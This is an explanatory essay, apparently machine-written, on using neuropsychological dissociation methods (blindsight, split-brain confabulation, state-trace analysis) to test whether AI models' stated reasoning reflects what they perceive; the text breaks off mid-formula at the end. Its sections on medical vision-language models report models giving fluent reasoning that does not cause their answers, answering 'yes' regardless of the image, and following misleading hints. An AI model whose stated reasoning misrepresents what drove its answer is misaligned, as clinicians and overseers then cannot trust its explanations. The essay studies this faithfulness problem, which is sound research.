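# Neuropsychological dissociation tests and the gap between what AI models perceive and the reasoning they state

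## What a dissociation is, and what it would separate in an AI model

Neuropsychologists study how brain damage changes thought and behaviour. They call a result a dissociation when damage impairs one task and spares another, and they use such results to argue that the two tasks depend on separate mental processes. Researchers now run comparable experiments on AI models. They remove or alter part of a model, or part of its input, and record which outputs get worse. They hope to learn, among other things, whether the reasoning a model writes depends on what the model has registered about its input.

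An AI model given a chest X-ray and a question about a lung nodule might write that there is "a well-circumscribed hyperdense mass in the right lower lobe", that this suggests a nodule, and that the answer is therefore yes. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026), an audit of two medical models, gives this as an example of the kind of statement a clinician has to decide whether to trust. It sounds like a radiologist's reasoning, but the model could have written the same words whether it found the mass in the image and reasoned from it or produced a stock description of a nodule because the question mentioned one.

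Good test scores don't establish that a model is using the image either. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. LLaVA-Med-7B, a small medical model, answered 2,513 of them and said yes every time. For 452 of the questions, drawn from a collection in which every finding is present, always answering yes scores 100%, so accuracy on those questions alone would make the model look like an expert. The test used bare yes-or-no answers, and the model might behave differently when describing an X-ray in free text.

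### Single and double dissociation

*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea behind the method to the French physician Bouillaud, who wrote in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if each can break down without the other. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, according to Caplan's encyclopedia entry *Double Dissociation* (2018). Teuber was a psychologist who followed a group of brain-injured war veterans for about thirty years, according to the memoir *Hans-Lukas Teuber* by Hurvich, Jameson and Rosenblith.

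Teuber's own example concerned sight and touch. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes people worse at telling things apart by sight. If the same people can still tell things apart by touch, that is a single dissociation. Teuber thought this was not enough to conclude that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular. As the philosopher Martin Davies (2010) explains in an article also called *Double Dissociation*, visual discrimination might simply be the more vulnerable ability, so that damage of this kind affects it first. Teuber therefore asked for a patient with damage somewhere else who was worse at telling things apart by touch but not by sight. The scores below are invented and assume that healthy people get about 95% on both tasks.

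| | Telling shapes apart by sight | Telling shapes apart by touch |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A (temporal-lobe damage) | 55% | 94% |
| Patient B (damage elsewhere) | 93% | 58% |

The top row alone is a single dissociation, and both rows together make a double dissociation. The bottom row counts against the explanation that sight is merely the more fragile ability. If it were, patient B, who has lost a good deal of touch, should have lost at least as much sight.

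Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" needs a double dissociation. Davies disagrees that a double dissociation is conclusive, as did commentators as early as the 1960s. Davies argues that it supports separate processes as the best available explanation, never the only possible one, and that how good the explanation is depends on whether the tasks and the damage meet certain conditions. Davies also points out that Teuber's definition required two different lesion sites, which later cognitive neuropsychologists stopped requiring when they turned from the brain to the mind. Experimenters on AI models can restore this requirement because they choose where to damage the model.

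For the X-ray model, the two columns become a measure of what the model picks up from the scan and a measure of the reasoning it writes. The rows become two interventions. If experimenters blank out the scan and the model still produces fluent findings (models do describe images that nobody gave them), they have a single dissociation. A double dissociation also requires an intervention that disrupts the written reasoning but not what the model picks up from the scan. The comparison with patients is imperfect because blanking out a scan is more like covering a patient's eyes than damaging the brain. To get closer to a lesion, experimenters have to intervene on the model's internal workings.

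### Inside a vision-language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position in the text. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, which therefore holds a running total of the layers' contributions. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions. The rest comes from a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

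A vision-language model adds two parts in front of the language model. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into vectors. A connector then converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model handles them much as it handles words. LLaVA-Med has this design. Bhowal and Mahanta describe its connector as a lightweight linear layer between a standard image encoder and the language model Mistral-7B. Xie and Alanwar (2026) observe in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that most systems that take in images, audio or robot actions use the same design.

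When the model writes its final "yes", attention can reach the image, the question, and all the reasoning the model has just written. The architecture does not force the answer to depend on the reasoning, or the reasoning to depend on the image. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) likewise start from the observation that any token in a language model may depend on any earlier token, so it takes an experiment to find out which dependencies a given model relies on.

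Experimenters have a few standard tools for testing for dissociations in a model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as whether a nodule is present, from the model's internal activity. Ablation removes or neutralises part of that activity, or part of the model's weights (the numbers set during training), much as a lesion removes tissue. In a swap, experimenters replace one piece of internal information with another during processing and see which outputs change.

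### Encoded, used and reported

Perceptual encoding is information about the input in a model's internal activity, whether or not the model uses or reports it. Stated reasoning is text in which the model describes its input or gives the steps or reasons behind its answer, including the chain of thought it writes before its final answer.

Suppose the scan does show a nodule. The model has encoded the nodule if its internal vectors carry that information, and the usual evidence for this is a successful probe. It uses the nodule if changing that information would change its answer, and it reports the nodule if its text mentions it. A model may encode the nodule without using it, if the information never affects the later layers. It may also use the nodule without reporting it, if the nodule changes the answer to "yes" but the text discusses the size of the heart instead. Finally, it may report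 a nodule it never encoded, because questions about nodules usually had "yes" as their answer in the training data. Such a report will often be correct, so a correct report is weak evidence that the model encoded the nodule.

Use is the hardest of the three to define. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) offers a workable definition, calling a model "visually reliant" if removing the image or replacing it with an uninformative one changes the model's predictions. This tests whether the image matters at all, but not whether the nodule does. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with another patient's and kept the question the same. When the new X-ray differed on the finding in question, Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of the answers it had previously got right. When the new X-ray agreed on the finding, it changed 13.6%. The image was therefore affecting the answers,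 but the finding the question asked about had almost no effect. For Gemma-4-26B the figures were 53.6% and about 22%, which is consistent with imperfect use of the relevant information.

### Three causal arrangements

Scan, reasoning and answer can hang together in several ways, and the word "independent" means something different in each.

In a chain arrangement, the scan shapes the reasoning and the reasoning shapes the answer, as a reader of the X-ray report would naturally assume. The scan affects the answer only through the reasoning, so the two are independent only once the reasoning is fixed. Fu and colleagues found a text-only parallel in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long passage of "thinking", then a tidier set of steps, then an answer. On multiplication problems, when they replaced the thinking with random content and left the steps alone, accuracy went from 99.0% to 98.8%.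 When they randomised the steps, it fell to 65.2%. The thinking may well have shaped the steps, but once the steps were fixed, it had almost no further effect on accuracy.

In the side-product arrangement, the scan shapes the answer directly and the reasoning has no influence on it, so rewriting the reasoning would not change the answer. The reasoning can still be accurate and agree with the answer every time, because both come from the same scan. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, call this structure "common cause" and describe the model as explaining an answer it already has.

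They found both structures in a single model, OpenAI's since superseded GPT-3.5-Turbo. On school-level word problems, putting wrong numbers into the model's written steps cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while a misleading hint in the instructions ("I think the correct answer is...") had no effect, which fits a chain. On the addition of long numbers, wrong numbers in the steps barely mattered (78.2% to 76.4%), but the misleading hint cut accuracy to 22.8% even though the model's own steps were left unchanged. The written steps looked equally methodical in both tasks, so whether the model reasons in its text has to be asked separately for each task.

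The third possibility is idle input, where expectations from training or from the wording of the question produce both the reasoning and the answer. The scan affects neither, so replacing it with another patient's would produce the same text, though the model may still encode the scan internally. Bao and colleagues' scheme has no exact counterpart because they worked without images. LLaVA-Med-7B's unvarying "yes" fits this description, at least for the answers.

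Some medical models do use the images they are given. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports a test in which five models answered the same questions with blank images in place of the real ones. Accuracy dropped by roughly 25%, and the score for the written reasoning dropped by 30 to 51%. The loss was mostly in the parts of the reasoning that described the image or connected it to the case, while general medical knowledge held up better. The image therefore affected these models' written reasoning even more than their answers, so idle input cannot fully account for their behavior. The test does not show whether the reasoning then affected the answers.

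Causal analysis has a standard way to separate these possibilities. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied it to written reasoning, treating the reasoning as a go-between from problem to answer. Adapted to the X-ray, let *x* be the original scan and *r* the reasoning that the model writes for it, let *x′* be a different scan and *r′* the reasoning for that one, and let *Y*(*x*, *r*) be the probability that the model answers yes, given a scan and a text. Then:

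Direct effect = *Y*(*x′*, *r*) − *Y*(*x*, *r*)

Indirect effect = *Y*(*x*, *r′*) − *Y*(*x*, *r*)

Changing the scan while keeping the original text gives the direct effect. Keeping the original scan but replacing its text with the other scan's text gives the indirect effect.

| Arrangement | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Reasoning when the scan changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | None | Present | Changes |
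| Side product | Present | None | May or may not change |
| Idle input | None | None | Stays the same |

Real models will mostly show mixtures. Fu and colleagues expect any model of this type to blend reasoning and explaining, and direct and indirect effects can easily occur together. But the table shows that some popular experiments can exclude little. If changing the scan changes the answer, that rules out idle input but not the chain or the side product. If editing the reasoning changes the answer, that rules out the pure side-product account, but the scan may still be idle, because text that doesn't depend on the scan can still affect the answer.

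LLaVA-Med may be an example of this. Bhowal and Mahanta took the model's written reasoning about a radiology image, changed one clinical detail (such as left to right, or present to absent), and had the model continue from the edited text as if it had written it. When the edit implied a different answer, the model gave that answer 73.5% of the time. This fell to 33.3% when they presented the same text as outside evidence, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the text reaches the model. Lotfinia and colleagues found that swapping the X-ray never changed any of the model's correct answers. The two teams used different question sets, so their results can't safely be combined into one finding. But both results would occur if the model's answers followed its written reasoning and neither depended on the image.

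Another difficulty is that a reasoning step can shift a model's answer regardless of what the step contains. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied models that can zoom in on part of an image while they reason. After each zoom, they measured the change in the correct option's probability lead over its strongest rival. For DeepEyes, the lead grew by an average of 0.412 when the model received the enlarged detail it had requested, and by 0.359 when the experimenters substituted a detail from elsewhere in the same picture. Most of the gain therefore came from the act of zooming, whatever the zoom returned. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the gain depended on receiving the requested detail.

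## Patients whose perception and spoken account come apart

A person's perception and their account of it can fail separately. Some patients with brain damage respond accurately to things they say they cannot see, and some blind patients describe what they claim to see in front of them. Comparisons of these patients with AI models rely on a few cases, and researchers still disagree about several of them.

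### Blindsight

The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, handles most of the signals from the eyes. When an injury destroys it on one side, the patient reports being blind in the opposite half of the visual field. In the early 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues tested D.B., a man with damage on the right who said he saw nothing to his left. They flashed lights there and asked him to guess where each one appeared. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, D.B.'s eye movements corresponded only weakly to the position of the light, but he could point to it quite accurately, especially when it was large. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. Scientific American reports that the results astonished D.B., who had thought his guesses were random.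 Weiskrantz called the condition blindsight.

In a later test, D.B. had to say during which time interval a stimulus had appeared. He scored 87% in his blind field and 50%, which is chance, in his sighted field, according to Scientific American's *Blindsight*. He still scored 84% in the blind field when the two sides were tested in random order so that he could not prepare for either. But D.B.'s results are hard to interpret. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), points out that metal clips in D.B.'s brain prevented anyone from mapping the damage properly, and that D.B. seems to have recovered some sight over the years. D.B. probably told X from O by the slant of the lines, since he did no better than chance on pairs of shapes whose lines had the same orientations.

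Much of the argument therefore concerns G.Y., who lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a road accident at the age of eight. As a boy, he recalled, "I literally used to walk into lamp-posts." *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes an experiment in which a spot moved through G.Y.'s blind field and he pressed one of two keys to give its direction, guessing if necessary. With two other keys he indicated whether he had had any experience of the spot, however slight. As the researchers lowered the contrast, G.Y. reported an experience on far fewer trials, but his accuracy stayed high.

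Persaud and Cowey (2008) tested whether G.Y. could use such information flexibly. A striped pattern appeared in the upper or lower part of one side of his visual field, and he had to choose the part where it had *not* appeared. As the contrast rose, he got better at this on his good side but worse on his blind side. According to Phillips, at high contrast on the blind side he chose the pattern's actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was told to choose it (64%). Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information was not conscious, since otherwise G.Y. would have used it to answer correctly. A 2022 review, *The nature of blindsight*, describes his performance on this task as at chance, but 62% wrong answers would be systematically worse than chance.

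### Unconscious vision or cautious answers?

Phillips thinks blindsight is conscious vision of a very poor and unusual kind, which patients are reluctant to call seeing. The argument relies on signal detection theory, which separates how much evidence a person has from how much they require before saying yes. Suppose that a stimulus raises a person's internal evidence by *d′* standard deviations on average, and that *c* measures how strict the person is, with zero as neutral. If the evidence varies in a bell-shaped way, and equally with and without a stimulus, then:

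Share of stimuli the person reports = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

Share correct when choosing between two intervals = Φ(*d′*/√2)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The second formula has no *c* because the person picks the interval with more evidence. If *d′* is 1.5, a person with a neutral criterion reports 77% of the stimuli. With a *c* of 2, about the value Azzopardi and Cowey (1998) measured for G.Y., the person reports only 11%. In both cases the person picks the right interval 86% of the time, so a single source of evidence can produce accurate guesses but few reports.

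Phillips explains the exclusion task in the same way. G.Y. may have followed the rule "choose as usual, unless I actually see the pattern, in which case choose the other place". If he rarely counted anything as seeing, he would rarely have switched.

Some of the best evidence for this view is how much the wording of the question mattered.

Stoerig and Barth (2001) showed G.Y. bright white stimuli in his blind field and told him to press a button "when you see something". He hardly ever pressed it, except near the centre of his vision. When they changed the instruction to "when you are aware of something", he responded across large parts of the blind field.

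Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that G.Y. might have known that something had appeared, perhaps by noticing his own eye movements, without any experience of what it was. Such awareness could not explain how he told one stimulus from another. They rely more on an experiment by Persaud and colleagues (2011), who showed weaker stimuli on G.Y.'s good side so that he was equally accurate on both. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, which counts against general caution as the explanation, but his bets there predicted less well whether he was right. Phillips answers that the two sides look so different to G.Y. that he judges them by different criteria. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc, and note that healthy people do not easily keep separate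 criteria for separate locations.

Other patients have not settled the matter. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, concluded that their patient, G.R., had degraded conscious vision. According to Phillips, she denied awareness when she had to answer yes or no, but on a four-point scale she reported vague experiences when she performed above chance. Phillips also cites another patient, S.L., whose results are less helpful. In one orientation test in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, she was right 53% of the time when she reported a brief glimpse and 55% when she reported nothing. Neither figure was reliably above chance, so the test showed no ability that her glimpses could explain.

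A more technical dispute concerns yes-or-no answers and forced choices, which should give the same estimate of sensitivity (*d′*) after a standard correction. Azzopardi and Cowey found that they did for moving stimuli in G.Y.'s blind field, but that his forced choices showed more sensitivity to static ones. Yoshida and Isa found a similar gap in monkeys, in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*. Phillips adopts Azzopardi and Cowey's later explanation that G.Y.'s criterion for answering yes may drift from trial to trial, which would make his yes-or-no answers look less sensitive than they are. Michel and Lau ask why it should drift only for static stimuli, and suggest that G.Y. lacks a conscious experience of them that would help him keep it steady.

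Both sides accept that G.Y. used visual information that he did not report. They disagree about whether he experienced it and whether a second, unconscious signal is needed to explain his guesses. The most useful points for a comparison with AI models are the one both sides accept and the warning that a missing report may reflect a strict standard for reporting.

### D.F. and the slot

In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged a region on both sides of the brain that processes the shapes of objects in a woman known as D.F. She could see colour and texture but could not recognise things by their shape. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes the best-known test of her vision. Experimenters set a large slot at various angles in an upright disc. D.F.'s reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the real one, but she could put her hand or a card through the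 slot without difficulty. Video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it began to move. She also failed when she had to match the angle by turning a card without reaching towards the slot, so the difficulty was not with speech.

David Milner and Melvyn Goodale took this as evidence for two visual pathways, one for perceiving objects and one for guiding movement. Optic ataxia usually follows damage to the second pathway. As *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* explains, patients with optic ataxia can describe what they see but have great trouble acting on it. This is the reverse of D.F.'s pattern, so together they form a double dissociation. However, *Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports thinning in D.F.'s parietal cortex, part of the pathway that the theory treats as spared.

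When D.F. reached for objects, her fingers also opened to suit their width, though she could not report their size. Thomas Schenk (2012) offered another explanation for this. In ordinary grasping, she touched the object at the end of each reach and could learn from the result. Schenk had her look at an object in a mirror while she reached behind the mirror. When there was no object there to touch, her grip no longer matched the width of the one she saw.

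D.F. could match her grip to a target's size without touching it, but only if she could see it at the time. In *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, she mimed grasping targets. With the target in view, her grip varied with its size as much as healthy people's did. When she mimed after a delay, her grip did not vary with size at all. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) reviewed the studies of touch in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* and concluded that D.F. relied on touch no more than healthy people do.

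Schenk also questioned whether perception and action are the right categories. As *Sharing the World* describes, D.F. could judge which of two dots was nearer to her finger but not which was nearer to a cross. Both are perceptual judgements, so the information she kept may have been about where things are relative to her hand. This would change the explanation of the slot experiment, but not the finding that she misreported the slot's angle while orienting her hand to it correctly.

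### Blind patients who describe what they see

In Anton's syndrome, by contrast, damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain makes patients blind, but they deny it. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* describes how they talk and behave as though they could see, until others notice them walking into walls, falling over furniture and describing objects that are not there. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* notes that their pupils may still react to light because the pathways at the front of the visual system are intact.

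Blindness alone does not seem to produce the denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a 57-year-old man whose earlier strokes had left him able to perceive only light. He did not deny his loss of sight then, but he began to deny it after another stroke five years later, and nobody knows why. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours the theory that damaged connections in the parietal lobes cut the visual areas off from other brain regions, and it describes what the patients make up as filling in missing input.

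These clinical observations are much less controlled than the experiments on G.Y. The 83-year-old woman in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* also had mild dementia, which might have contributed to what she said. An ordinary eye examination also cannot rule out the kind of residual vision that forced-choice tests revealed in D.B. Some patients with Anton's syndrome might register more than their doctors can tell, though any such vision evidently does not keep them from walking into walls.

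### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a more controlled case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Their patient, P.S., had epilepsy surgery that cut the main connection between the halves of his brain. After this operation, each half receives only the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a chicken claw to P.S.'s left half and a snow scene to his right half, then asked him to pick related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

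The shovel matched the snow, but the half of P.S.'s brain that controlled speech had not seen the snow. It based its explanation on the claw and the sight of his hand pointing at a shovel. This resembles the side-product arrangement, except that P.S. explained a choice he had already made, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before it answers.

Healthy people do something similar. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only about 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even when the researchers counted later suspicions. The rest of the time they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a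 detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had and that therefore could not have been the reason for their original choice. Johansson and Hall named the effect choice blindness. It shows that people without brain damage can give fluent, specific explanations that are wrong, although these participants could see normally and were describing the photograph in front of them.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

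If people can give reasons that played no part in a choice, they might also reason without being able to put their reasoning into words. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two men with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Both men scored at or near chance on grammar tests. For example, they had trouble working out who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin".

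In one task the men saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A., aged 78, solved 19 of 25 rules, and G.S., aged 50, solved 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of completing patterns of shapes, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages. Michalowski reports in *Separating logic and language* that although they had lost the usual means of explaining their reasoning, they could still convey some of the rules by gesture or sketch.

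Brain scans of healthy adults supported the same conclusion. The language areas responded no more to hard verbal syllogisms than to easy ones, and only slightly more when people were discovering a number rule than when they were applying one.

By contrast, group studies of aphasia reviewed in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* found that stroke patients with worse language also did worse on non-verbal reasoning. Kean and colleagues respond that a stroke can damage neighbouring areas that serve other functions, so the two abilities may decline together without depending on each other. Baldo and colleagues raise a harder objection in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015). They argue that the patients who reason well have mostly lost grammar but still understand words, and may still have inner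 speech. This appears to be true of S.A. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, a patient with the same initials, apparently the same man, could not name any pictures aloud but understood single words well and wrote the names of 24 of 60 pictures.

The results are therefore good evidence that adults can solve these puzzles without working grammar, but weaker evidence that they can do so without words. The two men did not attempt the verbal syllogisms, and both had learned to reason long before they lost language.

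### What the cases establish together

G.Y. and a patient with Anton's syndrome look like a double dissociation only because "report" means something different in each case. For G.Y., who perceives without reporting, researchers counted how often he acknowledged a stimulus that was really there. For the patient with Anton's syndrome, who reports without perceiving, doctors notice fluent descriptions that are false. If a report has to be accurate, the patient with Anton's syndrome has lost both report and sight, so only G.Y. shows a dissociation. If it only has to be fluent, G.Y. never lost it, because he could describe whatever appeared on his good side, so only the patient with Anton's syndrome shows one.

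A difference in criterion might account for part of the contrast between G.Y., who said no when a stimulus was present, and patients with Anton's syndrome, who in effect claim to see things that aren't there. To test this, researchers would have to give both the same stimuli, including blank trials, and collect forced choices as well as reports. A lax criterion would still not explain where the detailed descriptions come from.

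D.F. and the patients with optic ataxia make a better pair, but they separate perceptual judgement from movement, and neither of these is reasoning. P.S.'s case is the most relevant to the question about AI models, because Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew what each half of his brain had seen and could compare it with his explanation. However, surgery had disconnected the two halves, so his case cannot show that perception and explanation are separate processes in an intact brain.

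A few well-documented cases are enough to show that someone who responds correctly to a thing may be unable to report it, and that someone who gives a fluent reason may have had no access to the real one. The cases don't show that perception and explanation are separate systems, especially since simulations of covert face recognition have produced a comparable gap in a network without a separate system for awareness.

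## When a dissociation justifies inferring separate processes

In the dominant model of memory in the 1960s, new information had to pass through a short-term store to reach a long-term one. A patient known as H.M. fitted this model. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits in order, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. He seemed to have kept the first stage and lost the second. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied K.F., who had damage to the left parietal lobe after a head injury. When they gave him two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. According to Davies, Shallice had at first told Warrington that such a case was "theoretically impossible".

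The single-route model ruled out K.F.'s pattern, so his case led psychologists towards models with a second route into long-term memory. H.M.'s case could not have had this effect, because the single-route model predicts his pattern when the later stage fails. Even the inference from K.F. depends on assumptions about his tests, his injury and the available alternatives.

### The premises

The tests have to measure what researchers think they measure. If K.F. had struggled only with digits, he might have had a problem with numbers, but he did just as badly with letters and words, so a problem with short-term memory is more likely. Written reasoning is much harder to analyse in this way. In the blank-image test of medical models, for example, a single score for "reasoning" would have mixed descriptions of the image with general medical knowledge, which was less affected.

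Damage also has to remove something without reorganising what remains. Max Coltheart, a leading defender of the method, calls this assumption subtractivity. Under it, brain damage can delete components or connections but cannot create new ones. Davies points out that a patient who finds a new way of doing an old task does not necessarily violate this assumption, because the new way may use only old components. But researchers may then wrongly conclude that the damage spared a process that the patient is managing without. G.Y.'s brain, for example, had years to adapt between his childhood accident and the experiments. An AI model's remaining weights do not change after an ablation unless someone retrains the model, although later layers may compensate within the same run.

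A related premise is that the undamaged parts go on working as before, as far as their inputs allow. An undamaged part that receives corrupted input from a damaged one may produce faulty output, and its failure is then weak evidence of what it normally does.

Combining evidence from different patients requires another assumption, which neuropsychologists call universality. Results from H.M. and K.F. can be used to describe one memory system only if their memories had the same structure before their brains were damaged. Nobody can check this for two people, but experimenters can guarantee it for an AI model by damaging two copies of the same model. The conclusion may then apply only to that model.

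Even if all of this holds, separate processes may never produce a dissociation, because they could be so intermingled in the brain that any injury affects both. The absence of a dissociation is therefore weak evidence for a single process.

The last premise is that no account with a single process fits the results. This is where most of the trouble lies.

### When one task is harder

Shallice (1988) gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so a damaged reading system fails on them first. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. Shallice calls a dissociation caused by such a difference in difficulty a resource artefact.

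Suppose that two tasks depend on the same process, and let *r* be the share of its capacity that survives an injury. Task A needs the process to succeed once, and task B needs it to succeed twice in a row. If *r* is also the chance of success each time, the scores are:

Score on A = *r*

Score on B = *r*²

| Surviving capacity (*r*) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
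| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When *r* is 0.8, the patient scores 0.80 on A and 0.64 on B. If the cutoff for normal performance is 0.75, the patient counts as normal on A and impaired on B, which is a classic single dissociation. Healthy people get full marks on both tasks, so matching the tasks on their scores would not have shown that B was harder.

The same problem affects comparisons between a model's answers and its explanations. An explanation can go wrong in more ways than a one-word answer and is harder to guess correctly. When the medical models received blank images, their reasoning scores fell further than their accuracy, which would be unsurprising even if the same process produced both.

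### What two patients can rule out

Whether a second patient with the opposite pattern solves the problem depends on what "opposite" means. In the invented scores below, both tasks again depend on a single resource. Scores on task A stay high under mild damage and then drop sharply as damage increases, while scores on task B decline steadily.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 (mild damage) | 95% | 70% |
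| Patient 2 (severe damage) | 10% | 30% |

Patient 1 does better on task A than on task B, and patient 2 does better on B than on A, but patient 1 outscores patient 2 on both tasks. This shows only that patient 2 has more damage, although many people would call it a double dissociation.

As Davies explains, Shallice's solution is to compare the patients with each other on each task. Patient 1 must score higher than patient 2 on task A and lower on task B. A single resource cannot produce this result if scores on both tasks never fall as the resource increases. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the amounts of the resource that patients 1 and 2 have left. Patient 1's higher score on A would require *r*₁ to be greater than *r*₂, but patient 2's higher score on B would require the opposite. The argument holds for any tasks that meet this condition, however much they differ in difficulty and whatever the shape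 of the curves relating score to resource.

The scores in the earlier illustration of Teuber's definition pass this test, because each patient beats the other on one of the tasks.

The proof assumes that more of the resource never makes a score worse. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing whether a process raises or lowers each score. They argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and that researchers should look instead for a pattern in which the two scores move together across one pair of conditions and in opposite directions across another, which they called a reversed association. A single process can't produce this pattern if each score only ever rises or only ever falls as the process gets stronger, because the scores would then either always move together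 or always move in opposite directions.

Dunn and Kirsner claimed that a reversed association shows that two processes exist and that they are independent of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, gave a counterexample to the claim of independence. Suppose that performance on a task is the sum of two processes, *p*₁ + *p*₂, and that the second weakens as the first grows, so that *p*₂ = −*p*₁². Performance is then *p*₁ − *p*₁², which rises from 0.16 to 0.25 as *p*₁ goes from 0.2 to 0.5, and falls back to 0.16 when *p*₁ reaches 0.8. If performance on a second task simply improves with *p*₁, the two scores first rise together and then move in opposite directions, even though the first process completely determines the second.

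In a transformer, the weights that one attention head assigns to different positions add up to one, so giving more weight to the image means giving less to the text. A reversed association between a visual task and a verbal one might therefore reflect competition for attention rather than independent control of the two.

### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, extends the comparison to many patients or conditions. Researchers plot each patient or condition as a point, with the score on task A on the horizontal axis and the score on task B on the vertical axis. If both scores rise with one resource, the points must all lie on a curve that never turns down. If one point is further right but lower than another, they can't both lie on such a curve.

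A single dissociation does not rule out a single process. If damage lowers the score on A and leaves B unchanged, the scores before and after damage can both lie on a flat stretch of one curve that relates A to B and never falls. More dissociations of this kind do not help if they all fit the same curve. A slight improvement on B would be stronger evidence for separate processes than no change, because B would then rise as A fell, which such a curve does not allow.

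However, two underlying quantities need not be two systems. In *State trace analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues obtained two distinct curves from one kind of simulated network by changing only its learning rate.

### Two tasks that share every process

Suppose now that two processes, *p* and *q*, both contribute to both tasks, in different proportions:

Score on A = 0.7*p* + 0.3*q*

Score on B = 0.3*p* + 0.7*q*

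With both processes intact, at 1.0, both scores are 1.00. An injury that cuts *p* to 0.2 and one that cuts *q* to 0.2 produce the following:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| *p* cut to 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| *q* cut to 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

One injury leaves the score on task A higher than the score on task B, and the other injury does the reverse. The injury with the higher score on A also has the lower score on B, so a single resource cannot explain the scores. But A and B do not have separate processes, because both tasks use every part of the system.

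Many tests have a ceiling, which can make a task look spared even when underlying performance on it, 0.76 here, is well below the healthy score. If any underlying performance of 0.75 or more earns full marks, and lower performance earns marks in proportion, each patient scores 100% on one task and about 59% on the other. This is a perfect double dissociation between tasks that share every process.

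Davies describes this possibility as a pair of complementary resource artefacts. Shallice gives an example in which it is hard to speak of separate processes. One patient has a blind patch 15 degrees from the centre of gaze but sees well at 9 degrees, and another has the reverse. Together they show a double dissociation between seeing at 9 degrees and seeing at 15, but the cells that serve the two places are neighbours in one continuous map and do the same kind of work.

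For the X-ray model, a double dissociation between what it picks up from the scan and the reasoning it writes would therefore show only that at least two things inside the model vary separately. The reasoning might still draw on the scan every time the model writes it. To show that it does not, experimenters would have to change what the model has encoded from the scan and find that the reasoning stays the same.

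### When one measure is a report

Reporting takes steps that perceiving does not. A person who reports a light has to register it, decide that the experience counts as seeing, and find a word or press a key. Let *e* be the chance that perception succeeds and *n* the chance that all the later steps do. Then:

Accurate report = *e* × *n*

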